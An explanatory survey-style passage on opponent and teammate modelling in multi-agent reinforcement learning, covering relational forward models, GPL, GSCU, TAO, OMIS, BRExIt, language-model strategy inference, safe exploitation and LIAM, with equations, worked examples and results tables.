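$$u' = \phi^u\Big(\sum_k e'_k,\; \sum_i v'_i,\; u\Big)$$

Here $s_k$ and $r_k$ are the sender and receiver of edge $k$, and each $\phi$ is a small neural network. The updated edge $e'_k$ is called a message. Each vertex adds up the messages it receives, so their order doesn't matter and their number can vary. A game with two agents and 15 objects has 32 edges, and the same game with four agents has 72, but the three networks stay the same.

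An RFM chains three such blocks. The first is an encoder that processes the current state of the game. The second is recurrent, with a memory for each edge, each vertex and the whole graph. Because it comes after a round of messages, it can remember relations between things as well as their positions. The third is a decoder that outputs probabilities for each agent's possible actions. Training minimises the usual $-\log q$.

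### One step with two agents and a stag

Suppose two agents must both reach a stag to catch it. Agent 1 is next to the stag, while agent 2 is four squares away and has just moved towards it. The graph has four edges: from the stag to each agent, and between the agents in both directions. Training determines what the messages contain, but they could work like this:

1. The encoder computes four messages, each from the two vertices it connects. The stag's message to agent 1 conveys that an available stag is adjacent. Agent 2's message conveys that agent 2 is four squares away and has just moved closer.
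2. Each agent's vertex combines its incoming messages with its own attributes. Agent 2's vertex now includes its distance from the stag. The stag's vertex gets no messages, because no edge leads to it.
3. The recurrent block sends a second round. Agent 2's message to agent 1 can now include agent 2's relation to the stag, and the memory can add that agent 2 has been approaching it for three steps.
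4. The decoder sends a third round and predicts, say, that agent 1 will stay with probability 0.8 and that agent 2 will keep approaching with probability 0.9.

### Predicting recorded games

Tacchetti and colleagues first tested the RFM as an observer of trained agents in three games. In Cooperative Navigation, two agents on a 6-by-6 grid earn a reward whenever they cover both target tiles. The second game was the coin game that Raileanu and colleagues used to test SOM. In Stag Hunt, agents can collect apples alone for 5 points or catch a stag together for 10. They recorded 500,000 episodes for training and held out another 2,500. They scored each model by how many steps it predicted correctly for all agents before its first mistake.

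Two of the models they compared with the RFM also learn about relations. One is NRI, which Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, and which must infer which objects affect each other. Its encoder reads the objects' trajectories and assigns an edge type to each pair. One of the types can mean "no interaction". Its decoder predicts the objects' motion, using a separate message network for each type. Like MeLIBA, NRI is a variational autoencoder, but its hidden variables are the edge types. Interactions may have so little effect over a single step that the decoder could ignore them, so Kipf and colleagues train it to predict ten steps ahead.

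NRI correctly identified 99.9% of the connections among five simulated particles joined by invisible springs, and 82.1% among five charged particles. On recorded basketball plays, it predicted movement better than a recurrent network without a graph, but no better than a version with a fully connected graph. NRI is trained as if relations stay fixed, so Kipf and colleagues used only four-second clips of one kind of play.

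The other model, *VAIN* (2017), also needs no graph in advance. It gives each agent a weighted sum of the other agents' encodings,

$$P_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\, e^c_j,$$

where the weight $w_{i,j}$ is a single number that the network computes for each pair. The relation between two agents can therefore only strengthen or weaken what one contributes to the other, whereas an RFM's message is a whole vector that depends on both.

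All the models did about equally well in Cooperative Navigation. The RFM was clearly better than NRI in the other two games, and consistently better than VAIN. Tacchetti and colleagues describe NRI as identical to the RFM except that it infers the graph, and suggest that this step works badly when the importance of a relation emerges only during the episode.

The two models without relations did worst. One was an RFM in which each vertex connected only to itself. This largely cut agents off from the apples and stags as well as from each other, so we can't conclude much about relations between agents from its poor result. The other, a recurrent network that received all the vertices' attributes as one long list, is a fairer comparison because it had the same information.

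The scoring method exaggerates differences in accuracy. If a model predicts each of two agents correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will average 4.3 steps before its first error in a 32-step episode. At 95%, it will average 8.9. Höpner (2020) repeated part of the study in a master's thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models*, and notes that the score also favours models that do well early on. A model that got only the first step wrong would score zero. Plain accuracy can also mislead. Höpner's navigation agents walked to a tile and stayed there, so always predicting "stay" was right 88% of the time.

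### What a large message means

Tacchetti and colleagues also used the trained RFM to study the agents. They measured the size of each message, $\lVert e'_k \rVert$, and found that it was related to what the receiving agent did next. In Stag Hunt, an agent was most likely to move towards or away from the objects that sent it the largest messages. The messages from a stag grew when the stag became available and shrank when the agents caught it.

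Messages between the two agents changed similarly. They were larger just before the agents caught a stag than just after, and they grew when a stag became available. A new apple, which an agent can collect alone, made no significant difference. Messages were also larger when apples were scarce and the agents had to compete for them, although the correlation was modest ($r = -0.39$).

Tacchetti and colleagues interpret message size as a measure of influence. The patterns in message size make sense given the rules of the game, but they don't show that one agent caused another's behaviour. The model learned from recordings, so a large message shows at most that information about the sender helped to predict the receiver's behaviour. For example, if both agents start moving whenever a stag appears, agent 2's movement could help to predict agent 1's even if agent 1 ignores agent 2.

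A message's size is also an imperfect guide to how much it affects the model's prediction. If the next layer gives no weight to the first number in each message, the message $(0, 1)$ affects the prediction more than $(3, 0)$, which is three times as large. And a model can predict well even when it gets some relations wrong. For the charged particles, Kipf and colleagues found that NRI predicted about as well as a model given the true graph, although it identified only about 82% of the connections correctly. The mistakes did little harm because distant particles barely affect each other.

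A direct test would be to move agent 2 in the simulator, rerun the step and see whether agent 1 acts differently. Tacchetti and colleagues stress that their analysis needs only records of behaviour, which makes it usable for sports or wild animals. But the direct test would be hardest to run in those cases.

### Does a teammate help or hinder?

The same network can predict each agent's remaining return instead of its next action. Tacchetti and colleagues used this to ask whether agent 2 was helping agent 1. They compared the predicted return from the full graph with the prediction after removing the edge between the agents:

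$$\hat R_{\text{full}} = M(R_1 \mid s_1, s_2, z), \qquad \hat R_{\text{pruned}} \approx \int M(R_1 \mid s_1, s_2, z)\, p(s_2 \mid s_1, z)\, ds_2.$$

Here $M$ is the model's estimate, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states of the two agents, and $z$ is everything else. Half the training graphs lacked the edge, so that the model would learn to handle both kinds. If $\hat R_{\text{full}}$ is higher than the estimate without the edge, the researchers conclude that agent 2 is helping, and if it is lower, that agent 2 is hindering. The difference was positive around the time of a stag capture and largest just before it, as expected when a capture requires two agents.

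However, the pruned estimate is for a world where agent 2 is present at an unknown location, not one where it is absent. Suppose agent 1 can expect a return of 20 when agent 2 is near the stag and 10 when agent 2 is far away, and the two cases are equally likely. The pruned estimate is then 15. When agent 2 is far away, the difference is 10 − 15 = −5, so the method counts agent 2 as a hindrance, even if agent 1 would also have earned 10 alone.

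Removing the edge may not hide agent 2 completely, because the vector $u$ in Tacchetti and colleagues' architecture collects information from every vertex and passes it to the later blocks.

### An RFM inside a learning agent

In the last experiment, a learning agent had its own RFM and played with pretrained experts. The RFM started untrained and learned alongside the policy. Its input was the same graph as before, which identified every object and included each agent's last action, and its training labels were the other agents' actions. The policy received the RFM's predictions as an extra layer of the image. If the RFM predicted that a teammate would move up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, the squares above and below the teammate had those values in the extra layer.

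In two-player Stag Hunt, the agent with an RFM scored above 25 after about 600,000 steps, compared with about 1 million for an agent without one. With four players, it took about 500,000 steps, again compared with about 1 million. In Cooperative Navigation, the agent without an RFM needed twice as many steps to score above 25 consistently. (That score is impossible in the 20-step episodes that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, with 1 point per step. Höpner's version has 30 steps.)

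Tacchetti and colleagues report that, in the coin game, the agent with an RFM learned faster and got better at distinguishing its teammate's colour from the one that carried a penalty. Höpner, however, judges the gain in learning speed in this game insignificant. Tacchetti and colleagues also suspect that the baselines in Raileanu and colleagues' study were weak, because even their own plain agents did far better than SOM had.

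"Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning" argues that the RFM gave the agent no new information, because the games were fully observable and each agent's view covered the whole arena. This is nearly true, although positions do not always reveal actions. But the plain agent had to learn from pixels what a stag was and where it stood, while the RFM's input graph listed this information. Some of the gain may come from that input rather than from predicting teammates. Giving the same graph to an agent that predicts nothing would separate the two effects.

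Höpner repeated the experiment with mixed results. In Stag Hunt, the agent with the RFM reached a reward of 20 in about 3 million fewer steps than the plain agent, averaged over only two training runs. But each update took about twice as long, so the plain agent got there up to ten hours sooner. In Cooperative Navigation, the RFM made no noticeable difference over four runs. Giving one version of the agent its teammate's true action probabilities made no noticeable difference either. The agents went to the nearest tile, or to the other one if it was taken, so they had little use for predictions.

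Höpner's RFM also predicted less accurately than the original, perhaps because the pretrained teammates behaved differently. In Stag Hunt, they competed for apples and did not hunt stags together.

During both training and use, an RFM needs every agent's last action and a description of the whole state that identifies and locates every object. A robot with a camera would need another system to produce that description, and that system could not describe an agent behind a wall.

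### Teams that change

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) uses an RFM as one part of a larger system for ad hoc teamwork, in which a single agent must cooperate with teammates it has never trained with. In the open version, teammates can also join or leave during an episode.

Their method, GPL, has three parts. A recurrent network gives each teammate a type vector based on its behaviour so far. An RFM turns these vectors into action probabilities. A third network estimates the value of everyone's actions together, as a sum of terms for single agents and for pairs:

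$$Q(H, a) = \sum_j Q^j(a^j \mid H) + \sum_{j \neq k} Q^{j,k}(a^j, a^k \mid H),$$

where $H$ is the controlled agent's history. To choose an action, the agent averages this value over what its teammates might do, weighted by the RFM's predictions. DRON's mixture of experts only imitated this average. The sum over pairs keeps it affordable. Nine teammates with five actions each have almost 2 million possible combinations of actions, but GPL needs only about 1,000 terms for each of its own possible actions.

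In three games, Rahman and colleagues compared GPL with a graph network that estimated Q-values directly, and with a version of that network that also received action predictions. In foraging, agents combine their skill levels to collect objects. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters must surround a prey, and in FortAttack, a team defends a fort against attackers. The table shows average returns in games with up to five agents, after training with up to three. FortAttack was tested with up to ten agents after training with up to six, split equally between attackers and defenders.

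| | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Graph network with predictions as input | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| GPL | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude from the training results that predicting actions raises returns only if the agent combines the predictions with joint action values. The Wolfpack result in the table doesn't fit this, because predictions helped enormously there as a plain input. Still, GPL did best in all three games. One likely reason is that its policy doesn't have to learn what the predictions mean. Höpner thought that having to learn this might be a problem when predictions are added to an image.

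### Teammates out of sight

GPL as described so far sees the whole state. Rahman and colleagues then hid most of it. In foraging, for example, the agent could see only the surrounding 5-by-5 area of a 12-by-12 grid. It now had to estimate which teammates existed, where they were, what types they were and what they had just done. The researchers tried three ways of representing these estimates:

- An autoencoder computes one vector per teammate from the agent's own observations and actions.
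- A variational autoencoder computes a distribution over such vectors, and the agent averages its action values over samples from it.
- A particle filter keeps several complete guesses about the hidden facts, called particles, and weights each by how well it fits the observations. This version must know the full set of agents that could appear.

A new navigation game shows why such estimates matter. The agent earns 1 if it and a teammate cover two distant destinations, but loses 0.2 if it arrives while the other destination is empty. If particles with a total weight of 0.7 place an unseen teammate at the other destination, the agent's expected reward for stepping onto its own is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.64$, ignoring later rewards. The expected reward is positive at any weight above about 0.17.

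The system receives the true state and the actions of observed teammates during training, but in use it needs only the agent's own observations and past actions, far less than an RFM or the original GPL requires. The table shows average returns with teammates the agent had not encountered in training.

| | Foraging | Wolfpack | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL with autoencoder | 0.76 | 23.78 | 0.24 |
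| GPL with variational autoencoder | 0.80 | 23.32 | 0.17 |
| GPL with ten particles | 0.61 | 18.12 | 0.02 |
| Original GPL, treating observations as states | 0.77 | 21.28 | 0.07 |
| DVRL (no teammate model, ten particles) | 0.07 | 19.29 | −0.11 |
| PPO (no teammate model or memory) | 0.03 | 18.43 | −0.24 |

The two autoencoder versions did well in every game, but the original GPL was close behind in foraging and Wolfpack. Its recurrent type network already stores information about what the agent has seen, and a teammate that moves out of view looks much like one that has left the team. Using the true state as a training target seems to have helped most in the navigation game, where the agent had to reason about teammates it could not see. Even there, the 95% ranges of the autoencoder version and the original GPL overlap.

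The two single-agent methods, DVRL and PPO, kept up with some GPL versions in training but did badly with new teammates, especially in foraging and navigation. They lack GPL's graph networks, joint action values and action predictions, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three made the difference.

Rahman and colleagues also tested each GPL version's inferences, including those about the actions of teammates out of view. The versions that predicted actions best tended to earn the highest returns. The particle filter was best at inferring which teammates existed, but this did not make up for its poor predictions of their actions. The tests used a single recorded episode per game, and teammates never changed their policies while they were present.

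*Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025), a survey of methods for strategic multi-agent settings, calls this extension of GPL more realistic because it allows for partial observability. However, the extension still relies on the true state during training. *RecBayes* (2025) treats any need for states or teammates' actions, even in training, as a limitation. Its recurrent Bayesian method uses neither, but the agent can work only with teams and tasks it already knows.

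## Adapting to unfamiliar, changing or deceptive opponents

An opponent model may face opponents unlike those it learned from. In the foraging game, Petran and Edelkamp found that their agent kept an advantage of 0.31 to 0.52 over an agent without an opponent model when each faced an unfamiliar forager. Against a tracking adversary, the advantage disappeared in the scenarios where training had gone well.

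An opponent can also change its policy between episodes, or mislead the agent into learning the wrong thing. Several methods deal with this by recording the opponent's play while the agent is in use and adjusting to it.

### Exploiting the opponent or playing safely

*Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent two policies and a way to choose between them. The method, GSCU, first learns policy embeddings from recorded play, then trains a single policy to exploit any opponent given that opponent's embedding. During use, the agent keeps a probability distribution over embeddings and updates it from the opponent's behaviour. Because the agent doesn't have to match the opponent to one known type, an opponent that falls between two types can have an embedding between theirs.

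This greedy policy may do badly if the estimate is wrong. GSCU therefore also has a fixed conservative policy that ignores the estimate, and an adversarial bandit algorithm chooses between the two. Bandit algorithms repeatedly pick from a set of options and see only the reward of the one they picked. The adversarial kind allows the rewards to change in any way, even if an opponent controls them. A standard example, EXP3, gives each option a weight and usually picks options in proportion to their weights. After option $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its weight changes to

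$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp(\eta\, r_i / p_i),$$

where $p_i$ was the probability of picking it and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for options that the algorithm rarely tries. A reward of 0.5 from an option with probability 0.1 counts as 5.

Theorists judge such algorithms by their regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the reward it would have received from the best single option. Fu and colleagues show that GSCU has a better regret guarantee than sticking to either policy, and they report that it outperformed earlier methods. Their code covers Kuhn poker and a predator-prey game, with familiar opponents, unfamiliar ones, a mixture of both, and opponents that adapt during play. Zhu, Du and colleagues use a related bandit algorithm for agents that know only some of the opponent's possible policies (*Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary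 Opponents With Partially Known Policies*).

### Learning from stored games

Practising against live opponents is often slow or impossible. In *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an agent using only stored games. Their method, TAO, uses transformers, which are networks that learn which parts of a sequence matter for each prediction. A transformer can learn in context, adjusting its output to examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed.

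In the first stage of training, an encoder learns embeddings from the opponents' observations, actions and rewards. Like Grover and colleagues' encoder, it has one loss for imitation and one for telling opponents apart. In the second stage, another transformer takes as input short stretches from several of an opponent's episodes and learns to imitate a near-best response to that opponent.

The stored games must therefore include good play against every training opponent. Someone has to produce that play first, which still requires much of the work of learning to beat each opponent.

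During use, TAO keeps the opponent's last $C$ trajectories and adds a new one after each episode. Jing and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this is equivalent to posterior sampling, in which the agent draws an opponent from its current beliefs and plays the best response to it. They also prove that TAO will come to recognise an opponent that appeared in its training data, but this proof does not cover unfamiliar opponents.

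The experiments used a soccer game and a three-player game in continuous space. Of eight opponent policies, five appeared in the training data and three did not. The opponent switched policy without warning every 50 episodes, for 2,500 episodes. The table shows average returns for one of two ways of dividing the policies. Prompt-DT is a transformer that receives only the agent's own trajectories. LIAM, by Papoudakis and colleagues, relies on local information during play.

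| | Soccer, seen | Soccer, unseen | Soccer, mixed | Three-player, seen | Three-player, unseen | Three-player, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 105.6 | 109.5 | 101.6 |
| TAO without first stage | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 69.3 | 81.5 | 67.4 |
| LIAM | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 83.6 | 60.5 | 70.5 |
| MeLIBA | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 72.4 | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| DRON-MoE | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 94.2 | 20.5 | 60.9 |
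| Prompt-DT | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 66.9 | −10.1 | 23.8 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the opponents differ in strength. TAO probably earned higher returns against unseen opponents because they were easier to beat. Its lead over the other methods is still largest against unseen opponents in the three-player game. With the second division of policies, TAO and LIAM tied at 33.5 against seen opponents in that game, but TAO scored 39.2 against unseen ones and LIAM scored 17.1.

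Jing and colleagues conclude from Prompt-DT's poor results that an agent's own trajectories are not enough for dealing with unfamiliar opponents. LIAM's results cast some doubt on that explanation. LIAM also lacks the opponent's records during play, yet it beat Prompt-DT against unseen opponents in three of four comparisons.

TAO performed worse without the loss that separates opponents than without the imitation loss. In Grover and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training with only the imitation loss gave tighter clusters than training with only the separation loss.

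### Predicting replies and searching ahead

TAO responds to its context directly. *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents OMIS, which also searches a few steps ahead before acting. Its transformer takes in the current state and a history of states and opponents' actions, and has three outputs: an actor that imitates the best response to the current opponent, an imitator that predicts the opponents' actions, and a critic that estimates the agent's remaining return.

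For each legal action $a$, OMIS runs $M$ short simulations. The imitator supplies the opponents' moves, the actor supplies the agent's later moves, and the rules of the game determine what happens. Each imagined opponent move joins the history for the next prediction. After $L$ further steps, the critic estimates the value of the final state:

$$\hat Q(s_t, a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{L}\gamma^{k}\, \hat r_{t+k} + \gamma^{L+1}\, \hat V_{t+L+1}\right].$$

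OMIS takes the action with the highest estimated value if the size of that estimate exceeds a threshold, and otherwise follows the actor. The size of the estimate thus serves as a measure of confidence, although a large estimate can also be wrong. The rule still helped in the foraging and cooking games.

Jing and colleagues trained OMIS on ten opponent policies and tested it in predator-prey, foraging and cooking games. The opponents switched policy every 20 episodes, and the test sets ranged from only familiar policies to only unfamiliar ones. OMIS had the highest average return in all three games. It did somewhat worse when it had to learn the rules of the game from data, but still beat the version without search.

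The imitator was often wrong, especially about unfamiliar opponents:

| Accuracy of predicted actions | All familiar | Equal mix | All unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 60.4% | 53.0% | 46.4% |
| Foraging | 63.1% | 59.2% | 56.3% |
| Cooking | 79.8% | 71.9% | 64.4% |

If errors were independent, the model would get three predictions in a row right about 22% of the time against familiar predators and 10% against unfamiliar ones. Search can still help because many wrong predictions do not change which action is best. But a poor model can do harm. Tree search with a scripted opponent model sometimes made the same actor perform worse, though it also used a different search algorithm.

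In theory, OMIS without search treats an unfamiliar opponent as the most similar one from training. The proof that search improves the policy applies to play against that training opponent, so it guarantees little when the two opponents are not much alike.

### A model that guides the search

OMIS takes the imitator's moves as given. *BRExIt* uses its opponent model more cautiously. It builds on expert iteration, in which a tree search plays training games and a network learns to imitate it. The search chooses which move to explore next by maximising

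$$Q(s,a) + C\,\frac{P(s,a)\sqrt{\sum_{a'}N(s,a')}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average result of a move so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, $P$ is its prior probability, and $C$ is a constant. Ordinary expert iteration uses the agent's own policy for $P$ on both players' turns. BRExIt uses the opponent model on the opponent's turns.

Suppose the model gives move X a probability of 0.9 and move Y 0.1. After 80 tries of X and 20 of Y, X has averaged a result of 0.2 for the opponent and Y 0.6. With $C = 1$, X scores about 0.31 and Y about 0.65, so the search explores Y next. The model's probabilities guide the early search, but the average results matter more as tries accumulate. The agent is therefore less vulnerable to a bad model, but also less able to exploit an opponent that keeps making the same mistake.

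The experiments used Connect4, with ten 48-hour training runs for each version against each of three fixed opponents. A BRExIt run with access to the opponent's true policy had more than a 97% chance of ending with a higher win rate than a run of ordinary expert iteration. With a learned model of the opponent, the chance was above 91%. A version that trained the network to predict the opponent but didn't use the predictions in the search did worse than ordinary expert iteration.

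Models trained on the opponent's full action probabilities were more accurate than models trained only on its chosen actions, but they rarely improved play. *BRExIt* relates this to a similar result in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020). However, each comparison had only six runs per version, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Learned models also take time to run. *Know your Enemy* (2023) reports that they drastically increased search time in Pommerman, partly because its prototype evaluated opponent moves one at a time.

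BRExIt trained and tested its agents against the same opponents, so the results do not show that it can adapt to new ones.

### When the history is late or incomplete

| | History needed in use | When it must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| GSCU | The opponent's play in past episodes and the agent's own rewards | Between episodes |
| TAO | The opponent's observations, actions and rewards in recent episodes | After each episode |
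| OMIS | States and opponents' actions, past and current | After each step |
| BRExIt's trained network | None | – |

If TAO's window holds five episodes, it contains only records of the old policy during the first episode after a switch, and some of them remain until the sixth. An opponent that switched every five episodes would always face an agent with some outdated records. OMIS also uses data from the current episode, which should help it detect a switch sooner. Jing and colleagues varied the time between switches from 2 to 20 episodes and found that returns generally rose slightly as switches became less frequent.

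Training versions of OMIS without the history from past episodes hurt performance more than training them without the history from the current one. These versions had learned to manage without the missing part, so a system that suddenly lost it during use might do worse.

GSCU can fall back on its conservative policy, which needs no information about the opponent. TAO and OMIS have no equivalent. TAO's requirements are particularly hard to meet because they include the opponent's own observations and rewards. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also object to OMIS's need for opponents' trajectories. Jing and colleagues leave games with hidden information to future work. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that a longer context lets its agent model more opponents but requires a larger model and more training.

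### Language models that guess strategies

A language model can describe an opponent's strategy in words without being trained on that opponent. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that does this in games where each player sees only part of the map. A program turns the agent's view into a textual map. A memory stores past observations, actions and rewards, and details such as the items players used in earlier encounters.

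From this text, the language model proposes a hypothesis about another player's strategy and predicts what that player will do next. Each hypothesis has a value $V$, which changes after every prediction:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V), \qquad r = 1 \text{ if correct},\ -1 \text{ if wrong}.$$

The agent accepts a hypothesis once $V$ reaches 0.7. Starting from 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which raise $V$ to 0.76. One mistake then lowers it to 0.23. Even for a hypothesis with a perfect record, a single error would lower $V$ from 1 to 0.4. These sharp drops help the agent discard outdated hypotheses quickly, but they make unpredictable opponents harder to model, because a hypothesis that is right 80% of the time has an average $V$ of only 0.6. When no hypothesis passes the threshold, the agent uses the newest one.

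Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios across four environments, including a cooking game, a prisoner's dilemma and two versions of rock-paper-scissors played on a map. It beat other language-model agents in most of the scenarios in each environment. It also beat agents trained by reinforcement learning in three of the four environments, although some of those agents had trained for about a billion steps. Each result is an average over five episodes.

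Later work gives the language model more structure. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025) maps the opponent's strategy to a few predefined features to make the plan easier to interpret and training more efficient. As with a goal list, someone must choose features that cover the strategies the agent will meet. *SOM* (2026), which is unrelated to Raileanu and colleagues' method, uses a structural causal model, which describes which variables influence which others. An agent can win without modelling its opponent well, and *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) is about diagnosing opponent modelling in language models.

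### Ten points gained and 23 lost

The opponents in the TAO and OMIS experiments switched at random, but a deceptive opponent can time its switches to do the most damage.

The next example is again rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent predicts that the opponent will play its most frequent move so far, and plays the move that beats it. If moves are tied for most frequent, the agent keeps its current prediction. It happens to start with paper.

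| Rounds | Opponent plays | Agent plays | Agent's points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Rock | Paper | +10 | 10 |
| 11–21 | Scissors | Paper | −11 | −1 |
| 22–33 | Paper | Rock | −12 | −13 |

The opponent gives up ten points to build a false record, then wins 23 points. The agent would have averaged 0 by playing randomly.

Forgetting old rounds faster does not solve the problem. If the agent expects the opponent to repeat its last move, an opponent that knows this can win every round after the first. The opponent plays scissors after its own rock, paper after its own scissors, and rock after its own paper.

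Jing and colleagues acknowledge that OMIS might struggle against opponents that keep learning or reasoning. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) tries to anticipate such opponents by simulating several levels of reasoning and mixing the results, but an opponent may still reason in a way the simulation leaves out.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm approached the problem by limiting how much an agent can lose. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game. They call a strategy for a repeated game safe if its expected total payoff is at least that value times the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does.

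One of their methods keeps an account of what the agent has won in expectation. If $k_t$ is the balance, $u$ the expected payoff of the agent's strategy $\pi_t$ against the opponent's actual move, and $v$ the value of the game, then

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\pi_t, a^{-1}_t) - v, \qquad k_1 = 0.$$

In each round, the agent plays the best response to its opponent model among strategies whose worst-case expected payoff is no more than $k_t$ below $v$. Using expected payoffs prevents it from risking money it won by luck.

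In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this agent never exploits anyone. It must start by playing each move a third of the time, which scores 0 on average against every opponent move, so the balance stays at 0. Safe exploitation is possible only if the opponent can make mistakes that lower its average score even against safe play. Ganzfried and Sandholm call these mistakes gifts.

Suppose the opponent can also forfeit a round, which gives the agent a point. It forfeits round 1, plays rock for nine rounds and then switches to scissors. The forfeit raises the balance to 1, so the agent can risk playing paper, and after round 10 the balance is 10. Each scissors then reduces the balance by 1. After round 20, the balance is 0 and the agent returns to random play. It has lost its gains, but the opponent cannot push its expected total below 0.

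An agent could instead start with a balance of 1 and risk an expected loss of 1 for the chance to exploit opponents who never offer gifts. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) studies repeated zero-sum games against unknown opponents, where this choice arises.

The guarantee requires the agent to know the rules and payoffs well enough to calculate the value of the game and the worst case for each strategy. The agent must also observe the opponent's moves. When some information stays hidden, such as the cards of a poker player who folds, the agent must assume the worst about it. The guarantee holds even if the opponent model is wrong. This is a major advantage over GSCU's regret bound, because an agent can have low regret over many rounds and still suffer losses along the way.

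Calculating the worst case is difficult in large games. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* does this during play, using a search that can move gradually between safe play and full exploitation. The method limits how much an opponent can exploit the resulting strategy. In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) seek low regret against several classes of opponent at once.

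When a game has more than two players, or the players share some interests, an agent can no longer use the value of a zero-sum game as a baseline. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes that the agent assume each opponent behaves as the agent's model predicts with some probability, and otherwise plays a best response. The designer must choose that probability, and building a reliable model may require expert knowledge, a large record of past games and many observations of the opponent.

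## Training with full records and acting on local observations

After training, TAO and OMIS still need records of an opponent's play. Papoudakis and colleagues asked whether an agent could use such records only in training, to learn a model of others that later needs only the agent's own observations. Their method is Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM).

LIAM uses centralised training with decentralised execution, a common pattern in multi-agent learning. The learning algorithm may use data from every agent, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. Many such algorithms use the extra data to estimate the value of a joint situation, whereas LIAM uses it to train a network to infer what another agent is probably seeing and doing.

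### From one agent's history to another's view

LIAM's encoder is a recurrent network. At step $t$ it has read the controlled agent's observations so far and its actions up to the previous step:

$$z_t = f_w(o^1_{1:t},\, a^1_{1:t-1}).$$

The decoder receives only the embedding $z_t$. One of its outputs, $f^o_u$, estimates the modelled agent's current observation, and the other, $f^\pi_u$, gives a probability for each action that agent might be taking. Training minimises

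$$L_{ED} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(f^o_u(z_t) - o^{-1}_t\big)^2 - \log f^\pi_u(a^{-1}_t \mid z_t)\Big].$$

The first term is the squared error in the reconstructed observation, and the second is the usual action-reconstruction error. Suppose part of the other agent's observation is the vector (1, 0, 0) and the decoder outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so the squared error is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If the decoder gave the other agent's action a probability of 0.5, the action error is 0.69, and together the two errors add 0.83 to the sum. The two terms have no separate weights, so the scale and number of the observation features affect how much each term contributes.

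The policy takes the agent's current observation and the embedding as inputs. Papoudakis and colleagues train it with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm that minimises the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r^1_{t+1} + \gamma V(o^1_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) - V(o^1_t, z_t)\big)^2 - \hat A \log \pi(a^1_t \mid o^1_t, z_t) - \beta\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o^1_t, z_t)\big).$$

The first term trains the critic $V$ to estimate the return. The second makes the policy more likely to repeat actions with a positive advantage $\hat A$, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic's estimate. The third encourages exploration by favouring policies with high entropy $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of randomness.

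The A2C loss does not adjust the encoder. The embedding therefore stores whatever helps to reconstruct the other agent's data, even if the policy has no use for it. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the program clears the encoder's memory and picks a policy for the modelled agent. It runs ten copies of the game in parallel.
2. At each step, the encoder updates $z_t$ from the controlled agent's latest observation and previous action, and the policy chooses an action. The modelled agent chooses its own action from what it sees.
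3. The program records both agents' observations and actions, along with the controlled agent's reward.
4. At regular intervals, the program uses the recorded batch to take one gradient step on $L_{ED}$ and one on the A2C loss.

In use, only the controlled agent's part of the second step remains, so the system needs just the encoder and the policy.

### Three games and five comparisons

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games, one cooperative, one mixed and one competitive. In the cooperative game, double speaker-listener, each agent must find the landmark of its own colour but sees only its partner's colour. The agents send each other a message at every step and share a reward equal to minus their average distance from their landmarks.

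The mixed game is foraging on a 20-by-20 grid with two agents and four pieces of food, some of which both agents must collect together. The controlled agent sees up to four cells in every direction, while its partner sees the whole grid. In the competitive game, the controlled agent is the prey of three predators. It gains 1 if a single predator catches it and loses 1 if two or more catch it together. The prey sees only what is near it, while the predators see everything.

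For each game, the researchers prepared ten policies for the modelled agents. Some foraging partners followed hand-written rules, such as walking to the nearest food, and others were trained with reinforcement learning. The predator teams mixed both kinds. In double speaker-listener, each partner combined a hand-written message code with a trained navigation policy.

The researchers compared LIAM with five other agents, all of which learned by A2C:

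| Agent | Input about the other agent in use | Extra data in training | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIAM | The other agent's trajectory | The same trajectory | The other agent's observations and actions |
| LIAM | None | The other agent's trajectory | The other agent's observations and actions |
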